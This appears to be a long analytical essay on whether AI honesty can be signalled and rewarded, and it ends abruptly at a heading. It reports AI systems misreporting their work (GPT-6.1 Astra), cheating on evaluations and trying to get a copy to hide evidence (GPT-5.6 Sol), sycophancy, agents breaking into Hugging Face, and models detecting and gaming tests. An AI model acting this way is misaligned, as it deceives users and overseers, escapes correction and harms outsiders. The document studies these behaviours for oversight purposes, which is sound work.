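The small numbers of runs are a limitation, but the main problem is that the results may not hold for other models or prompts. More runs would only give a more precise figure for one model under one set of prompts. The reflective note reduced fabrication by 17 points or more with one model and by about 60 with others, a difference that runs with GPT-4o alone would not reveal. GPT-5.1, the newest model in any of these experiments, dates from November 2025. Newer models could be more or less honest, as successive Claude models were in the vending-machine tests.

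The simulated buyers matter more, because a rating disciplines a seller only if buyers avoid badly rated sellers. Lei and colleagues' buyers bought everything, and Erlei and Meub's customers chose by price. On eBay, however, buyers do seem to pay somewhat more for a good record. Ratings may therefore have failed in these simulations more because of the AI buyers than because of the AI sellers. If people start to shop through agents that ignore a seller's past, ratings could lose much of their influence, even if sellers are no less honest than before.

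Warrants depend less on how buyers choose, because a cheated buyer can claim the stake without remembering anything about the seller. They are therefore the more promising remedy for claims that someone can check, such as what a watch case is made of. A marketplace could test this by requiring warrants from a random selection of its AI sellers and comparing their refunds and complaints with those of the other sellers.

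## Which evidence of an AI's honesty would be hard to fake?

Warrants work only after an agent has made a claim that somebody can check. A buyer who wants to know beforehand whether the agent will be honest needs other evidence. Under the condition for honest signalling, that evidence separates honest systems from deceptive ones only if a deceptive system, or its developer, would lose more by faking the evidence than it would gain from being trusted.

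### What a system's behaviour can show

A model's statement that it is honest is easy to fake, because any model can produce the same sentence. A statement about a particular action is better evidence, since someone may be able to check it against a log. OpenAI made such checks in 2026 when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October. The model sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

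A model that recognises an honesty test can fake a high score by behaving well until the test is over. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tracks how often a model remarks that it may be in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A fall in these remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped noticing tests.

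Suppose a model lies in one real deal out of ten. If it can't recognise tests, its chance of getting through 100 test deals without a lie is about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, its chance is about 61 per cent. Running 1,000 tests would reduce that to under 1 per cent, but only if the tests differ enough that the model fails to recognise a few, because extra tests with the same giveaway add almost no evidence.

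A failed honesty test is more informative than a passed one, because a deceptive model has no reason to fake dishonesty. OpenAI's tests caught Astra's false accounts, so today's models do not reliably hide such faults.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To fake this, a deceptive model has to plan without writing the plan down, which should be harder for a long scheme than for a simple lie. But if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out and still deceive. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to read the reasoning in full. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got this permission from the developers that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

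A model's internal states are probably even harder to fake, since a model doesn't choose the numbers it computes the way it chooses its words. Probes like the one used on Phi-4 in Among Us read those numbers, but a developer that trained a model against a probe might teach the model to evade it. Customers also have to trust someone else's report of the result.

A long record in real use is hard to fake because a deceptive system has to pass up the gains from lying while it builds the record. If an agent has made 3,000 sales and no buyer has discovered a lie, the rate of discovered lies is very probably no higher than about one in a thousand sales. But if buyers discover only one lie in ten, the agent could still be lying in one sale in a hundred.

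### Whose record is it?

A record of an agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour only if the record stays attached to whatever produced that behaviour. For example, a shop's sales agent might have a marketplace account and run on one version of a model, with instructions written by the shop. Buyers could attach a bad review to the account, the model version, the developer who trained the model, or the shop.

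The account is the easiest to track but also the easiest to abandon. The shop can also keep the account and change the model behind it, so buyers end up relying on a different model's record.

A record attached to the model version is a better guide, because copies of a version share the same training. A thousand copies making three sales a day each also build a record of 3,000 sales in one day. But another shop can run the same version with instructions to exaggerate and benefit from the good record until buyers notice. A later version can also be less honest than an earlier one, as Claude Fable 5 was in the vending-machine tests. If a developer retrains a model without renaming it, this hides the fact that the old record no longer applies. A developer can also escape a bad record by renaming an unchanged model.

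Developers and the firms that deploy their agents last longer than versions or accounts, and they have money to lose. The developer shapes an agent's behaviour through training and the firm shapes it through instructions, so it makes sense to record both names along with the exact version. If buyers recorded only the developer's name, one firm's lies would do the developer little harm, and honest firms using the same model would share the blame.

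Several proposals would create such records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes tying an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, and certifying facts about how the agent behaves. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback on agents and independent checks of their work. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat could buy one with a good record. The American standards agency NIST opened a consultation on agent identity in February 2026, but its main concern was whether an agent has authority to act, not whether it is honest.

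A registry can't stop renaming if a new entry costs almost nothing. Permanent pseudonyms like those Friedman and Resnick proposed would work better for the firms that deploy agents than for the agents themselves, because a firm can create any number of agents.

### Costly signals from developers

Buyers who cannot judge an agent may look to its developer instead. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined how governments and AI companies could make their intentions believable. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had applied signalling theory to AI development a few months earlier, but CSET sorted signals by the kind of cost involved. The last column below shows whether each signal would cost a deceptive sender more than an honest one.

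| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | One of CSET's examples | Does a deceptive sender pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Yes, if others notice and object |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in test facilities | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | Sustained verification of AI systems | Yes, if the checks can find what it hides |
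| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Yes, if only honest conduct recovers them |

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the same four kinds to ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a promise that is credible today may not last, because the gain from breaking it may grow to exceed the penalty and the sender's aims may change. They write about states, but both problems apply to companies.

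Many developers' safety policies consist of what Carnegie Endowment (2024) called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards ready or delay the model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays reporting by Axios, described the new policy as racing rivals rather than delaying a risky model. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies give in to the incentives, and that Anthropic stood out because it had talked most about safety.

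Competition can undo a sincere pledge. Suppose that breaking a pledge to pause would lose a developer $2 billion in trust. If the pause would cost $500 million in sales, the developer keeps its word. If rivals catch up and the same pause would cost $10 billion, honest and dishonest developers both do better by breaking the pledge. Anthropic's reversal is weak evidence that its pledge was insincere, but good evidence that the penalty for breaking it was too small. The reversal also did not shut Anthropic out of the capital markets. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market debut was only days away.

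Other developers had also let commitments slip. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks after its release in 2025, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside check makes a false safety claim riskier for a developer if the evaluator can find the problem and publish it. Developers have often invited outsiders to test a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a site that hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models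 for deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". The two companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free of editorial control, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

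OpenAI's terms turned out narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for access. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only internally, but it will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says it does not have employee-level access.

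Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's staff may also have become more cautious after the company fired three employees in October. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed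 this and cited the mishandling of sensitive information.

The more access an assessor has, the more a clean report lowers the chance that a developer is hiding a problem. Suppose half of all developers are hiding a serious problem, and an assessor with wide access would find and publish 80 per cent of such problems. A clean report then lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 50 to 17 per cent. If an assessor with narrow access would find and publish only 20 per cent of them, a clean report lowers the chance to 44 per cent.

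METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that an assessor can publish unwelcome findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

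Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason may well be sincere, but a developer with something to hide could give the same one, so the redactions alone don't show which kind of developer made them.

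Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

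### Law, liability and insurance

Agreeing to an audit that the law requires, as Illinois's audit law does, is not evidence of a developer's intentions, because every developer the law covers must agree. The audit can still discourage lying if auditors have the access they need and the penalty exceeds the gain.

In September, the leading American AI companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it, so a dishonest company could sign it as easily as an honest one. It may even have made a weaker promise the standard. OpenAI presented its November assessments as a way of meeting the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

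Liability works more like a warranty, since a careful developer expects to pay less than a reckless one. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Being open to lawsuits is not a signal, because no company chooses it, but a developer would send one by promising customers more compensation than the law requires.

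Buyers could compare AI developers by the price each pays for liability insurance. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careful developer about $10 million a year and the careless one about $100 million. The careless developer could not get the lower price, so the price would be hard to fake. If the insurer could not tell them apart, it would have to charge both the same, and buyers would learn nothing about either from the price.

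### Two readings of a cancelled release

OpenAI's decision in September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like a costly signal. The company gave up an October launch while competing closely with Anthropic, and announced the decision just before its developer conference. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company also publicly disclosed that its own tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. A company that cared only about sales would presumably have kept quiet about that.

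On the other reading, any developer would have held this product back. Astra carried on with tasks without asking permission and gave false accounts of its work, and few companies would want to leave such a model unsupervised. After the Hugging Face incident, another would have been especially damaging to OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out on 17 November, only seven weeks after the cancellation.

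Which reading is right depends on how likely a careless developer would have been to cancel the release too. Suppose that a careful developer would cancel such a release 95 per cent of the time, and that an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that OpenAI is careful. The cancellation raises that confidence to 61 per cent if a careless developer would cancel 60 per cent of the time, and to 90 per cent if a careless developer would cancel 10 per cent of the time.

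The two faults differ as evidence of how careful the developer is. Customers soon notice a model that exceeds its instructions, so even a careless developer would want to fix that. They are slower to notice false reports of finished work, so a careless developer might have released a model that gave such reports. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited both faults, so it is unclear whether the second alone would have been enough to hold back the model.

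Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws. This is the stronger signal, because customers would have wanted the model. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page account of it and gave access only to selected partners. But Anthropic gave up less than it would have by cancelling the model, since the partners could use it at once and a version with safeguards went on general sale in June. In the Astra case, an outside assessor could learn more by giving GPT-6.2 the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and checking whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

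## What does today's AI market reward?

OpenAI gave up an October launch when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. How often developers make such choices will depend largely on what brings them business. People choose the assistants they like, firms buy the models that do their work, and developers keep the versions that score best in training and testing. Each of these choices favours honesty only if whoever makes it can tell an honest result from one that merely looks good.

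### Do users prefer flattery?

Language models often agree with users or praise them when an impartial adviser would not, which researchers call sycophancy. This is deception in the functional sense if a user mistakes "you did nothing wrong" for an impartial judgment and keeps using the product as a result.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

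In one of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. They also trusted its competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more. They were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Participants frequently described the approving models as "objective" or "honest".

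This experiment compares approval with condemnation, so it does not show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most want to go on talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So a small majority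 preferred the assistant that agreed with them, even when a polite, balanced one was available.

More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The first was told to judge claims on their merits, two were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly, and the default had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, the first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

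On these ratings, a developer would lose approval by making its model more independent and gain none by making it more flattering. The independent-minded version was also the most reliable in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. It ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the default and 9 per cent for the strongly flattering version. The participants could not have known this, because they were discussing opinions. They may also have disliked the independent-minded version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions did not vary the two separately.

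*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants rated neutral or mildly affirming replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell once the replies became openly flattering, and participants recognised this as flattery. Users' choices therefore seem to favour moderate flattery, roughly the amount people don't notice or don't mind.

### Can users discover that a model is flattering them?

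Longer use of a flattering model does not seem to put people off. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an assigned AI every other day. People given the affirming model consistently found their conversations more helpful than those given the neutral or challenging model, and they felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

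Someone who dislikes an assistant can switch to another in minutes, but these users had no reason to switch. The advice may have harmed them in ways that are hard to trace back to the AI, for example if a friendship ended because they did not apologise. The friend also loses out, but has no say in which assistant the user chooses.

In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggest that users' preferences may shift once someone points out the flattery, much as people stop trusting a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. They didn't test this, but their later experiments suggest that a label saying "AI" isn't enough. People trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the quarrel just as much.

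Chat logs provide weaker evidence from real use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people whose conversations with chatbots had reinforced delusions. Conversations tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. The false claims may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to prompt them.

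### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in testing and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model became too flattering. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

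OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release looked good but did not measure sycophancy. In a small user trial, ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage figures suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It said the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

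Users' feedback thus helped to cause the problem and then to expose it. This may be because the thumbs-up button records one person's reaction to one answer, whereas after the release a very large number of people could compare answers in public. The flattery was probably also more obvious than in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, where nobody had an earlier version to compare with. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that users come to resent, but the trial suggests that subtler flattery can still please people after three weeks.

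### Do firms pay for reliability?

A firm that uses a model to write software or process invoices has more reason than a lonely user to want the truth, because it usually bears the loss when the model reports work that it hasn't done. Suppose each false report costs the firm $100, and one model makes a false report on 1 per cent of tasks and another on 4 per cent. The more honest model is worth up to $3 more per task. The firm can also usually identify it by checking 100 tasks from each model, because the less honest one will have more false reports about seven times out of eight.

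This gives firms a motive to pay for honesty and a way to identify it, but does not show that they pay for it. The Hugging Face break-in might have tested this, since it gave OpenAI's customers a reason to doubt the company's control of its models. The clearest example of a firm changing models afterwards is Hugging Face itself, which switched because of refusals rather than distrust. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported in July that leading American models declined to analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

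The CNA report describes fears that such refusals would drive customers to Chinese developers, but gives no count of customers who had left. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than the American models and had been gaining users since its launch the month before, so any move towards it would have had several causes. Hugging Face continued to deal with OpenAI after the break-in. Within a week of the switch, OpenAI said it had given Hugging Face trusted access to its models and was helping the company use them for defence.

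OpenAI's revenue doesn't show whether distrust has lost it customers. The Business Times reported in August that revenue was running at over $40 billion a year, and Axios reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and such a large jump in under seven weeks is a reason for caution. Even if both are right, total revenue can grow while some customers leave. If distrust had lost OpenAI a tenth of its August revenue, the rest would have had to grow by 94 per cent instead of 75 per cent to reach the same total. To find an effect, one would have to compare OpenAI's customers who knew about the incident with similar firms that didn't, or track how many renewed their contracts.

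Firms can catch a false report about their own work by checking it, but they depend on others to learn what a developer's agents have done elsewhere, which can take much longer. According to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion by 16 July and told the police before it knew that an AI developer's model was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked accounts on the site and looked for security flaws as early as May. A customer that reviewed its contract in July would probably not have known about the May activity.

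Once a firm does know, it may be able to switch quickly. Hugging Face found another model for one urgent task within days. A company that has built its products around one developer's model would probably need longer, and would also have to judge whether the alternative was more honest.

### Scores that reward cheating

Developers train models on tasks that a computer can mark, and buyers compare models by their test results. If the marking can't distinguish a solution from a trick, it rewards whichever comes more easily. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of cases from researchers who evolve computer programs, describes an attempt to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. The evolved repair passed by making the program return an empty list, which had no numbers out of order.

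In June, METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

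| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the uncertainty ranged from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A buyer who saw only the highest figure would have thought it far ahead of both. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond its best rivals.

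METR's usual rule prevents cheating from raising a score, provided that METR detects it. The same rule would not be enough to discourage cheating in training. Suppose a model can solve a hard task honestly one time in ten, and half of its cheating escapes detection. If success scores 1 and everything else, including detected cheating, scores 0, an honest attempt scores 0.1 on average and cheating scores 0.5. Cheating has a lower average score than honesty only if the developer deducts more than 0.8 for each detected case. If nine cheats in ten escape detection, the deduction has to be more than 8.

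METR's result does not show that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating in this way. METR notes that a task's wording and accompanying instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But agents pursuing a score have already harmed an outsider, Hugging Face. The break-in there began as a test of hacking skill. OpenAI said in July that its agents had been looking for the answer key, but METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

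### Cheats that adapt to the test

Punishing detected cheating also favours cheats that are harder to detect. The computer scientist Charles Ofria encountered this while studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random changes. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he had his system measure each altered organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

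Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop copying when they recognised those inputs, so the test never recorded their real speed. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, and the organisms evolved to use their speed-raising tricks only some of the time. One that used a trick half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards.

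Selection kept the programs that passed the test, although none of them could recognise a test. An improvement in a model's test record should therefore be treated with some suspicion. METR says that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating reassuring in one respect, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

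A cheating model directly misleads its developer or evaluator, who can discover the cheating sooner than any customer. METR did so during its evaluation, with access to the model's full reasoning. A developer can then correct the scoring and train again. Buyers who see only a published score can't tell how much of it came from cheating, and they may rely on it for months when choosing a model.

Ofria eventually solved his problem by tracking how fast each organism copied itself in the normal environment and deleting any that copied faster than its ancestors. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to monitor its real work. METR credits OpenAI with extensive monitoring of this kind inside the company. The incidents it found included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

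## Would honesty still pay if AI systems no longer needed human trust?

METR could expose GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and OpenAI could retrain the model, because people controlled both the tests and the model. Reputation also depends on people having power, since a seller fears a bad record only if it needs customers. If an AI system no longer needed anything that people could withhold, neither oversight nor reputation would give it a reason to be honest.

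### Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity

Hendrycks expects this to happen. He considers both direct reciprocity, in which one agent helps another that may return the favour, and the indirect kind, which works through reputation. He gives his argument in a few sentences:

| Step, in Hendrycks's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| "Reciprocity is based on a cost-benefit ratio" | Theoretical, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
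| Far more capable AIs "would likely find little benefit from collaborating with us" | Empirical prediction |
| "Cooperating with one another could be beneficial to AIs" | Empirical prediction |
| Humans end up "left out in the cold" | Follows if the other steps hold |

Hendrycks supports the first prediction with an analogy. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer them. In his lecture slides he goes further and sees "no upside to reciprocating with humans". The difference between little upside and none matters because even a small gain from trade can be worth protecting if the gain from cheating is smaller still.

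A partner's usefulness depends on what it controls as well as how clever it is. Unlike ravens, people own power stations, and as long as they do, an AI that needs electricity has a reason to keep their trust, however slowly they think. The prediction therefore depends largely on who will control the resources that AI needs. Hendrycks expects companies to hand much of this control to AI, because those that let it manage bank accounts and staff will outcompete those that don't.

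He also accepts that reciprocity can be a habit, without calculation, so an AI trained to be honest might stay honest after honesty had stopped benefiting it. Whether its successors would do the same depends on who chooses them and how.

### Are AI systems more like dogs or wolves?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that selection acts on AI systems, but it also acts on dogs, and most dogs are gentle. Breeders usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, so aggressive dogs have fewer young. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems do qualify, because GPT-5 came from people deciding to build it, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

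Competition can favour docile AI systems if people want them. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which have become safer while competing because passengers want safe flights. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its developers don't understand how it works. They reply that early plant breeders knew nothing about genes either, though some of their potatoes were poisonous.

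They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people breed some dogs to fight and may build AI systems to kill. A docile system can also be dishonest, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". The flattering assistants in the previous section were docile, and they pleased people by misleading them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that AI will be submissive or sycophantic because people select it for usefulness. That prediction offers some reassurance that AI won't dominate people, but not that it will be honest with them.

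An AI that knew what people were selecting for might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample, because they evolved to evade his test without having any aims. Similarly, Hendrycks argues that people have punished deception for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many deceive only when they expect to get away with it. Boudry and Friederich make a stronger point when they say that developers would have to miss the trait in one generation after another. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that developers and testers catch at least some of it.

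Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and Hendrycks's fears would then apply. They add that intelligent systems might plan their successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. But this would not protect people, because the systems would choose by their own criteria. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about them but still fears other kinds of AI catastrophe.

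### Two formal models

In his April 2023 Marginal Revolution reply to Hendrycks, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that such an alarming conclusion rested on verbal argument. He asked for a formal model in which people reproduce the AI systems that please them and can reward those systems by contract, as they do employees. Six months later, Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) posted the abstract of a paper whose model lets people reproduce the systems that please them but does not include contracts.

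*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an imagined economy of machines that make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's AI puts a fixed amount of output into copies of itself and the rest into goods for people. The economy works best when every machine makes exactly one copy, its own replacement. Firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity each one gets, so people can unplug any of them.

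If buyers can see exactly how each AI machine behaves, one that makes too many copies of itself can be worthless to them. Firms then have no reason to give it the electricity to make the extra copies, so it does not spread. But if buyers' information is slightly imprecise, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

Small deviations are very hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the market slows a machine's spread by 20 times the square of the number of copies it makes above one. A machine that makes 1.1 copies gains 10 per cent and loses 20 per cent, so it dies out. One that makes 1.01 copies gains 1 per cent and loses only 0.2 per cent, so it spreads. Monitoring ten times as strict would stop that machine, but one that makes 1.001 copies would still spread.

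Ely and Szentes assume that every machine loads its own AI onto the hardware it makes and that nobody can rewrite the code, so the machines are already feral by Boudry and Friederich's criterion. Their model also includes no collective response as goods run short. The result is therefore a poor forecast for AI systems that developers retrain every few months, but it shows that controlling the electricity may not be enough if people cannot see clearly what they are selecting.

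Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, come closer to what Cowen wanted, because people in their model can favour the systems that have helped them. A copy of an AI either helps people, which uses up a share *c* of its resources, or spends everything on its own replication. In each generation there is a probability *p* that a failure hits all copies of a model at once. People then restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. If *a* is the AI's own capacity to recover, as a fraction of what people can provide, and people give no other rewards, competition favours models in which the share of helpful copies is

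*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Helping works as insurance, since it slows growth in normal times but makes rescue more likely after a failure. The table shows the result when failures hit one generation in fifty and helping uses up 5 per cent of a copy's resources.

| Chance that people restore a helpful copy | AI's own capacity to recover, relative to people's | Share of copies that help |
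|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 75% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 41% | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears long before the AI can manage entirely without people. It also disappears if people are bad at telling which copies helped them. Lo and Zhao point out that checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so people may stop checking. When evaluation is imperfect, very harsh penalties make it more advantageous to fake helpfulness than to provide it.

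These numbers are illustrative, and helping people is not the same as telling them the truth. But the model supports Hendrycks on the main point, that an AI's good conduct towards people can fade as it depends on them less. It also supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that human choices can favour good conduct while the AI still depends on people.

### One large betrayal

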